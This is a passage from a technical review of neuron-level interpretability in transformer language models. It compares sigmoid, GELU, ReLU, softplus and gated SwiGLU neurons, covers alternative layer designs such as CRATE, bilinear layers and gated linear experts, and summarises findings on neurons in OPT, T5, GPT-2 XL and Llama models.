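The actual lists vary with the texts used to measure them, which limits the highest possible score. Lists of the top eight tokens from two separate sets of texts score 79.2% against each other for sigmoid and 72.4% for GELU. The sigmoid neurons' weights therefore predict the top eight about as well as the test can detect, while the GELU neurons' weights reach about four fifths of their limit. Sigmoid and softplus have similar scores even though only sigmoid has an upper bound, which supports Oskin's view that preserving order is what matters.

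How ReLU compares with GELU and sigmoid depends on the averaging method. In a smaller test with 256 candidate tokens, ReLU scored 51% for the top eight, below GELU's 60% and sigmoid's 74%. For the top 128, ReLU scored 14%, GELU −12% and sigmoid 68%. But when Oskin ranked the tokens within each text and averaged the ranks instead of the activations, ReLU had the highest share of matches in the top eight, at 76–80%, compared with 67–71% for sigmoid and 34–38% for GELU. Oskin's description of ReLU as the most readable function is based on this second method.

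Predictions also involved fewer parts of the retrained models. Oskin counted the neurons and attention channels that supplied 90% of the net support for the predicted token. The median was 53 with GELU, 34 with sigmoid, 36 with softplus and 32 with ReLU. Tracing their inputs back through the network raised these counts to 736, 99, 123 and 182, in the same order. The sigmoid in the attention layers may have contributed to this difference.

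### A predictable neuron can still be polysemantic

None of these scores measures how many meanings a neuron has. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has pre-activations of 3 for "Paris", 2.8 for "goalkeeper" and about −2 for everything else. Its weights correctly identify both tokens, so it would get a perfect score for its top two, even though it is polysemantic. A sigmoid neuron with random input weights should also score well, because sigmoid preserves whatever order the weights give.

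Oskin likewise points out that identifying the right tokens does not show that they belong together. The sigmoid neurons' token lists look more coherent than the GELU neurons', but they are still mixed. One contains "city", "home", "country" and "school", along with "enough", "asked" and "least". A typical GELU neuron responded to about 115 of the 512 candidate tokens. Sigmoid reduced that number by about a third, so its neurons still responded broadly.

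In the GELU model, only 28% of a neuron's response to its top 40 tokens came from tokens with related embeddings. When Oskin sorted the tokens by which earlier layers drove the response, they typically fell into four groups, some of them grammatical categories such as pronouns or auxiliary verbs. The test substitutes single tokens, so it can miss features that depend on a longer passage, such as "text in French".

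### The cost in accuracy

LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, gives a second measure of quality alongside perplexity.

| Activation function | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 19.0–19.7 | 24.8–27.4% |
| Sigmoid | 19.3–19.4 | 24.3–27.4% |
| Softplus | 19.3–19.8 | 22.4–26.9% |
| ReLU | About 10% higher than the others | 20.8–21.9% |

All eight softplus models trained well, but only five of the eight sigmoid models did, and the sigmoid range covers only those five. Oskin estimates that both functions lower LAMBADA accuracy by about one percentage point, though the ranges overlap too much to be sure.

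ReLU did clearly worse in Oskin's models, which Oskin attributes to the information it discards by turning every negative input into zero. However, the research group EleutherAI found almost no such disadvantage in an undated comparison of 30 activation functions in models with about 100 million parameters. ReLU's loss was 1.1482 bits per byte of text and GELU's was 1.1453, a difference of roughly 1% in perplexity. All 30 functions were within about 0.5% of each other in loss. Each function was tested in a single short run of 10,000 steps, so a larger gap might have appeared with longer training. ReLU's worse result in Oskin's models could also come from combining it with the sigmoid in the attention layers.

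### The cost in editing

Oskin also tried to add a new association to each model by changing one spare neuron. The neuron's new input weights responded to token A, and its new output vector promoted token B. An edit counted as a success only if B reached the top ten predictions where A occurred, B did not become more likely elsewhere, and the edit raised the loss by less than 10%.

The edit worked in 25% of attempts with GELU and in at most 1% with ReLU, sigmoid or softplus. At a pre-activation of zero, GELU outputs 0, but sigmoid outputs 0.5 and softplus outputs 0.69, so a neuron using either promotes B on every token. ReLU can also output 0, but the edited neuron's output was only about a ninth as strong as with GELU, and attempts to strengthen it damaged the model.

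Two repairs helped. One subtracts a threshold from the neuron's pre-activation, and the other changes nearby neurons' output vectors to cancel the constant signal. GELU did best with only the threshold, succeeding in 75% of attempts. With both repairs, ReLU succeeded in 36% of attempts, sigmoid in 33% and softplus in 27%.

Oskin also edited existing neurons to promote an additional token. This raised the token's score by at most 3.3 to 3.9 with GELU but by 6.3 to 9.3 with sigmoid and softplus. Oskin explains this by saying that GELU neurons have several unrelated roles that interfere with the edit, though differences in the scale of the models' internal signals might also contribute.

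Sigmoid and softplus neurons are never completely inactive, so they lack the exact activation sparsity that top-k provides. These functions make a neuron's weights easier to interpret, but they do not silence its weak responses, which would make it respond to fewer features.

### Two sigmoids in each neuron

Another of Oskin's designs gives each neuron two sets of input weights and applies a sigmoid to each result, producing two values, A and B, between 0 and 1. The neuron outputs A · B and A · (1 − B), each with its own output vector. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72, which means roughly "A but not B". The layer has half as many neurons as usual, to keep the number of parameters the same.

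Earlier networks built entirely this way had failed to train. Oskin added a term to the loss that pushes the first half of the layers to keep their information separate from the final prediction, and the second half to align with it. All eight models then trained well, with perplexities of 19.2 to 19.4. The weights for A predicted the neurons' inputs with a score of 79–83%, about the same as in the simpler sigmoid model.

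The second set of weights seems to separate some meanings. Oskin took the 40 tokens with the highest A for each neuron and split them by whether B was high or low. Embeddings within each group were on average 31% more similar to each other than those in the whole list. A random split made almost no difference. This suggests that the tokens that activate A often have several meanings, some of which B can distinguish.

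### Sparse coding inside a language model

Some researchers have redesigned the whole MLP block instead of only its activation function. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built sparse coding into a transformer called CRATE. They call it a white-box model because each layer approximates a step in optimising an explicit mathematical objective. Its version of the MLP block computes

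a₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀz − ηλ)

a₂ = ReLU(a₁ + ηDᵀ(z − Da₁) − ηλ)

and outputs Da₂. Here z is the input after layer norm, η is the step size and λ controls the threshold. Each column of D is both the input weights and the output vector of one neuron. The first step gives each neuron a rough activation. The second step subtracts what the active neurons already account for, so neurons with similar directions inhibit each other, as they do in the locally competitive algorithm.

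This competition can be weak after only two steps. Bai and Ma's code sets η and λ to 0.1. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the input (2, 0), the activations are (0.19, 0.11) after one step and (0.35, 0.20) after two. The locally competitive algorithm would eventually reduce the second activation to zero, but after two steps it is still more than half the first. Longer direction vectors would strengthen the inhibition.

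CRATE's activations were denser than GPT-2's. Bai and Ma explain that CRATE's neurons represent the whole residual stream, while GPT-2's neurons only compute an addition to it.

They compared explanation scores for the two architectures using three sets of test texts. Each cell gives CRATE's average score, then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Strongly activating and random texts | Random texts only | Short texts, mostly from the full range of activation |
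|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.089 | 0.101 / 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.081 / 0.042 | 0.070 / 0.020 | 0.114 / 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.091 / 0.036 | 0.084 / 0.014 | 0.112 / 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.080 / 0.054 | 0.064 / 0.031 | 0.104 / 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.068 / 0.063 | 0.051 / 0.027 | 0.089 / 0.087 |

GPT-2 scored higher with one layer and CRATE scored higher at every other size. The 103% improvement that Bai and Ma highlight is the increase from 0.031 to 0.064 in the six-layer models. Both scores are very low, perhaps partly because Bai and Ma used fairly small language models to write and test the explanations. With 12 layers, the two architectures were almost equal on two of the three tests.

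CRATE was also a worse language model. With one to three layers, its loss was 0.23 to 0.35 nats higher, a far larger gap than between SoLU and GELU. At 12 layers it had only two thirds as many parameters as GPT-2, partly because it also simplifies attention. Bai and Ma checked whether a weaker model simply gets better scores, but a half-trained CRATE scored lower than the finished one. The 12-layer CRATE also beat a six-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters on all three tests, though by only 0.004 on the short texts. These checks make it less likely that size or poor performance explains the gains, but they cannot separate the effect of sparse coding from that of CRATE's other changes.

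A sparse autoencoder made a much larger difference, raising GPT-2's score on the short texts by 0.38 and CRATE's by 0.35. This test favours rarely active units, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Even so, CRATE's own neurons seem to have gained little of the readability that a sparse autoencoder can provide.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function on its gate. Neuron a computes (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x), the product of two linear functions of the input x, so the layer is still nonlinear. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to analyse a layer from its weights, without collecting texts or images that activate it.

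Any chosen output of the layer is a weighted sum of such products, which one can write as xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors eᵢ of Q are directions at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues λᵢ give their importance:

output = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)²

Suppose one neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)x₁, another computes (x₁ − x₂)x₁, and the output is their sum. Each neuron depends on both inputs, but the terms containing x₂ cancel and leave 2x₁². The decomposition gives a single important direction, (1, 0), with an eigenvalue of 2. For the input (1, 2), the neurons output 3 and −1, which sum to 2. Applying ReLU to each neuron would change the −1 to 0 and the total to 3, so the x₂ terms would no longer cancel.

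The method can therefore make a layer readable even when its neurons are polysemantic. In handwritten digit classifiers, the most important directions looked like strokes or whole digits. The top directions had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, and keeping only a few per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Without added noise during training, however, some directions were concentrated on isolated pixels at the edges of the images.

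Because each term is squared, a direction responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite. Pearce and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained to recognise images that resembled either a particular "1" or its photographic negative. They decomposed the classifier's weights and found one dominant direction that matched the target image, which let them recover the rule from the weights alone.

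In a language model, they also found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token after "not". They first used sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to find the input and output features, and then used the bilinear weights to work out how the layer combined them. In language models, the method complements sparse autoencoders more than it replaces them.

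Bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly. Shazeer found that they did better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues report that the loss was the same for equal training time and slightly higher for equal data.

### Linear neurons with a separate gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also removed the elementwise function but kept a top-k selection. A separate gating network chooses eight neurons from a large pool and gives each a weight. The layer multiplies each chosen neuron's linear value by its weight and adds up the results. Once the gate has set the neurons and weights, the layer applies an ordinary matrix to its input.

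Schug trained several kinds of transformer with equal amounts of computation, and the new layer was competitive with GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers at all four compute budgets. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an activation function to the new layer's neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. Selecting neurons seems to provide enough nonlinearity by itself.

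To see whether the gate's selections had a recognisable meaning, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and compared the selections for different tokens. Those for "dog" were similar to those for other animals, and those for characters' names were similar to each other, but the word "wore" had no closely related neighbours. These patterns describe combinations of neurons, and a combination can have a clear meaning even if each of its neurons is also part of unrelated combinations.

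## Neurons in existing ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU models

Most studies of single neurons in language models examine models that weren't designed to be interpretable. The ReLU and GELU models in these studies are older. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's T5 came out in 2019, and Meta's OPT in 2022. Open models have since largely moved to SwiGLU, which is gated, so the findings about gated neurons are the most relevant to models in use today.

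### ReLU neurons in OPT and T5

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for every negative pre-activation, so it is easy to tell when it is active. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) relied on this to study OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, recording only whether each neuron was on or off.

Many neurons in the first half of the network never activated. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% stayed at zero throughout a varied sample of over 20 million tokens. These neurons may be permanently dead, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Either way, the layers had more neurons than they needed for common features. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent words and short phrases, which are few enough for individual neurons to specialise in, while later layers represent far more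 concepts than they have neurons.

Some of the active neurons were token detectors. A neuron counted as one if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of a few tokens (about five at most) and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens were usually forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The test counted any activation above zero, so it covered a neuron's whole range and not just its strongest responses.

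The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. The share of monosemantic neurons could be much larger, because a neuron that responded to all French text and nothing else would not count as a token detector. More than 80% of the detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens they detect. For example, a neuron that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word and suppresses "weather".

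Other neurons responded to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired in their own ranges of positions and together covered every position the model can handle. Each neuron has a single role, but someone who read only short snippets of the texts that activate it would find nothing in common among the snippets and might call the neuron polysemantic.

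*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how many ReLU neurons fire at once. Before training, about half of the neurons in T5-Base had a nonzero output for a given token. After training, the average was about 3%, or roughly 90 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. It was 6.3% for a vision transformer and below 10% for BERT. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but more active neurons in total.

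This sparsity is weak evidence that each neuron has its own feature. Li and colleagues also trained vision transformers on images with completely random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active in those networks too. A neuron that fires rarely can also have several meanings. In T5's first layer, 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, far more often than a feature such as "text in base64" occurs.

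Counting zeros does not work for GELU, which almost never outputs exactly zero. Li and colleagues instead compared the pre-activations of BERT models trained with different activation functions. With ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, most pre-activations became negative during training, which makes the outputs zero or small. This did not happen with tanh, which gives an output near −1 rather than near zero when its input is strongly negative. The tanh model was also less accurate. Most neurons therefore seem to have outputs at or near zero with any function that maps negative inputs to small outputs, not just with ReLU.

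They also added top-k after ReLU, as the later Sparse Transformer does. With a suitable k, the models performed about as well as ordinary ones and were more robust to corrupted inputs and wrong training labels. The experiments did not test whether the neurons were easier to interpret.

### GELU neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Explanations were worse for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. A neuron with a low score is not necessarily polysemantic. It could represent one concept that people have no word for, or GPT-4 could have missed a simple rule, since humans still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

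OpenAI also trained models with other activation functions, including a sparse one that Gabriel Goh suggested, and found that changing the function improved the scores. The neurons may not have fewer meanings as a result, because a new activation function also changes the activations being predicted.

Even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). For each neuron, they generated sentences containing words that fitted the explanation and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected texts on which the neuron fired and checked whether these fitted the explanation.

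The neurons fired on 64% of the words that matched their explanations, but only 50% of the words they fired on matched. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict because it counts any positive activation, however weak, but a monosemantic neuron should match its explanation across its whole range of activations.

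The original score missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with strong activations and five random ones. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "2000" and "2001", when the neuron responds only to "2000". The explanation would probably get a perfect score, since few random texts contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their explanations implied. For a neuron said to represent years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output in this way.

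### The four sign combinations of a gated neuron

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · v, where g is the gate's pre-activation and v is the linear value. Both g and v can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of a neuron whose gate detects that the next word should be a verb, whose linear value measures support for the word "review", and whose output vector promotes "review".

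| Gate g | Value v | Situation | Activation | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Verb expected, "review" likely | 5.72 | Promotes it strongly |
| 3 | −2 | Verb expected, "review" unlikely | −5.72 | Suppresses it strongly |
| −1 | 2 | Verb not expected, "review" likely | −0.54 | Suppresses it slightly |
| −1 | −2 | Verb not expected, "review" unlikely | 0.54 | Promotes it slightly |

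In a SwiGLU neuron, the gate mainly determines whether the neuron fires, and the value determines the sign. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate gives a large activation only if the value is very large. A positive gate allows large activations of either sign, so one neuron could represent two unrelated features with opposite signs.

Reversing the signs of both the value's input weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged. The sign of a neuron's main response is therefore arbitrary, so about half of gated neurons should have mostly negative activations.

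Measurements on existing models fit this expectation. Oskin amplified components responsible for a prediction and checked whether this had the expected effect on the tokens associated with their output weights.

| Model | MLP type | Components firing negative | Correct if the sign is ignored | Correct with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ungated | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gated | 48% | 52% | 96% |
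| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gated | 47% | 57% | 97% |

Predictions about gated models that ignore the sign of a neuron's activation are barely better than chance, because a neuron with a negative activation suppresses the tokens its output vector seems to promote. But these percentages do not show how many neurons have two meanings, since they would be the same if half of the neurons always had negative activations and the other half always had positive ones.

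### What gated neurons read and write

Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by comparing each neuron's output vector with its two sets of input weights, the gate's and the value's. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match. They ignored the sign of the gate's similarity, because reversing both the value's input weights and the output vector flips that sign without changing what the neuron does.

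| Role | Output matches the value's direction | Output matches the gate's direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Yes | Yes | Detects "review" and strengthens it |
| Conditional enrichment | Yes | No | Strengthens the case for or against "review" if a verb is expected |
| Depletion | Opposite | Yes | Detects "review" and weakens it |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | No | Weakens the case for or against "review" if a verb is expected |
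| Proportional change | No | Yes | Detects "review" and raises or lowers it depending on whether a verb is expected |
| Orthogonal output | No | No | Writes something different from what it reads |

In the early-middle layers of 12 models with SwiGLU or the similar GELU-based gate, conditional enrichment was the most common role apart from orthogonal output. Depletion became more common in the last layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote in a direction they also read, and the share reached half in some early-middle layers. More than 80% of this quarter were conditional enrichment neurons.

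The gate and value directions are usually nearly perpendicular, but they can still check for the same concept. If the gate reads (1, 0) and the value reads (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with both. The neuron has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane, whereas a single check would accept half. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It could make a neuron's positive response more specific, but the neuron also has strong negative activations in another quarter of the plane, where the gate is positive and the value is negative.

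One neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B has weights that relate to the word "again". Its strong positive activations often occur on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile", and its strong negative ones have no obvious connection with "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is weakly negative, and the neuron slightly promotes the word instead of suppressing it. A list of the neuron's strongest activations would not show this effect.

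Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from neurons they expected to be interpretable, so the examples do not show how common such behaviour is. The six roles also do not measure polysemanticity, because a neuron's output can resemble its input whether that input represents one concept or several.

### Circuits of SwiGLU neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that ordinary SwiGLU neurons are useful. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons were about the same size as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features once they changed where they measured the neurons and how they selected them. Researchers had widely assumed that the neuron circuits would be far larger.

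Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the score the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the wrong one. To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

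where "nothing" means that all units are at their averages. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that it is enough to produce the behaviour and that nothing outside it can replace it.

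Arora and colleagues made circuits about 100 times smaller by using the MLP activations before the down-projection as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which come after the down-projection and belong to the residual stream, where there is no privileged basis. If one neuron has an activation of 4 and the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it contributes (2, −2, 2, 2) to the output, so a circuit made of output coordinates needs four units to keep the effect of this one neuron.

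**Selecting neurons with a better estimate.** Researchers can't test every possible set of neurons, so they estimate each neuron's contribution and keep the neurons with the highest estimates. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in a sentence with the opposite verb form to its value in the original sentence, and averages the gradient of m over those steps. It needed ten backward passes here and gives noisy estimates in deep networks.

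RelP needs only one backward pass. For a given input, it treats the attention weights, the divisors in the normalization layers and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants. The gate and the linear value still multiply each other, so RelP also halves the gradient through each product. If SiLU(g) is 3 and v is 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient would give 6 for each. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, which adds up to the correct total. Arora and colleagues used this simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

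With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, but Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, and neurons also did well when the method had no sentences with the opposite verb form for comparison. Using neurons also avoids the uninterpretable error that an autoencoder leaves when it reconstructs activations imperfectly.

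The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the "state" group did not change the top answer when they amplified or suppressed it. They then varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 similar questions, and in most cases could switch the answer from the capital to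 the state. Of the 23 neurons, 13 have labels for negative activations, in line with Oskin's finding that about half of the components in gated models activate negatively.

### Why sparse circuits can contain polysemantic neurons

A circuit describes what neurons do on one task. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and HTTP requests. The subject-verb agreement test contains no HTTP requests, so the neuron appears to detect only plurals, and it takes up one place in the circuit, as a monosemantic neuron would. Similarly, a neuron can reliably control whether the model names a capital and still have other roles in other texts.

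The descriptions in the Dallas example suggest such roles. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly concerns Houston, and one neuron in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Both neurons have clear roles in this circuit, but their group names do not fully describe them.

Matching a sparse-autoencoder feature also doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because the feature itself may have several meanings. Zhang and Wang found that features with the largest share of the activation are harder to explain and more redundant than others. Across their autoencoders, the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, although each autoencoder had thousands of features.

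In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give more direct evidence from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They compared each neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary and searched for nearby directions that strongly affect a few tokens and hardly affect the rest. After finding each direction, they hid its main tokens and searched again, which produced dozens of directions per weight vector.

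Removing one direction from a neuron's gate weights nearly eliminated its activation on texts that matched that direction but left it almost unchanged on other texts. Removing a direction from the output weights made tokens linked to that direction appear 87% to 90% less often in text decoded from the neuron, while removing a different direction made them slightly more common. Different texts therefore activate the same neuron through different parts of its weights, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

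The number of directions doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because the search ran 50 times on each weight vector and had to find new tokens each time, so it would split a monosemantic neuron too. Part of the contrast on the input side also comes from the method, because Avrahamy and colleagues matched each text to the direction most similar to the model's internal vector for it. Descriptions of the directions still explained the neurons' activations better than chance. A language model picked the right description out of five for 49% to 60% of strongly activating texts, compared with 20% for guessing.

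### Why these models cannot isolate the activation function

OPT, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B differ in training data, size, width and training procedure as well as activation function. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion. The studies also measured different things, including on–off patterns, explanation scores and circuit sizes. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model hold more features without becoming less sparse, but they tested only gated models. Gerstner and Schütze say gating explains why depletion occurs early in GPT-2 and late in current models, though any of the other differences could be responsible.

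Models with the same activation function can have very different neurons. T5 and the OPT models all use ReLU, yet Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5. Within the OPT family, the version with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons and lacked the sparse token responses of the others. Voita and colleagues point out that this version applies layer norm after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before.

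The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Oskin counted how many components supply 90% of the net support for a predicted token in 12 existing models. OPT had the fewest, a median of 31, compared with 60 to 330 for SwiGLU models. But when Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a prediction with all others at that position set to zero, OPT needed the most, a median of 16, compared with two to six for SwiGLU models.

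Oskin used the same measure on existing models and on the purpose-built models of the previous section, which have the same training data, size and training schedule. The measure is the share of neurons whose responses to single tokens are more concentrated on a few tokens than those of 95% of random directions in the same layer. About 5% of neurons would meet this threshold by chance.

| Activation function | Oskin's purpose-built models | Existing models |
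|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 64% | 11% (OPT 125M) |
| GELU | 38% | 22% (GPT-2) |
| SwiGLU | Not tested | 23–40% (nine models) |

ReLU neurons look less selective than GELU neurons in the existing models but much more selective in the purpose-built ones. The comparison between purpose-built models is also imperfect, because Oskin's ReLU model also has a sigmoid in its attention layers, but it controls for far more than comparing OPT with GPT-2 does.
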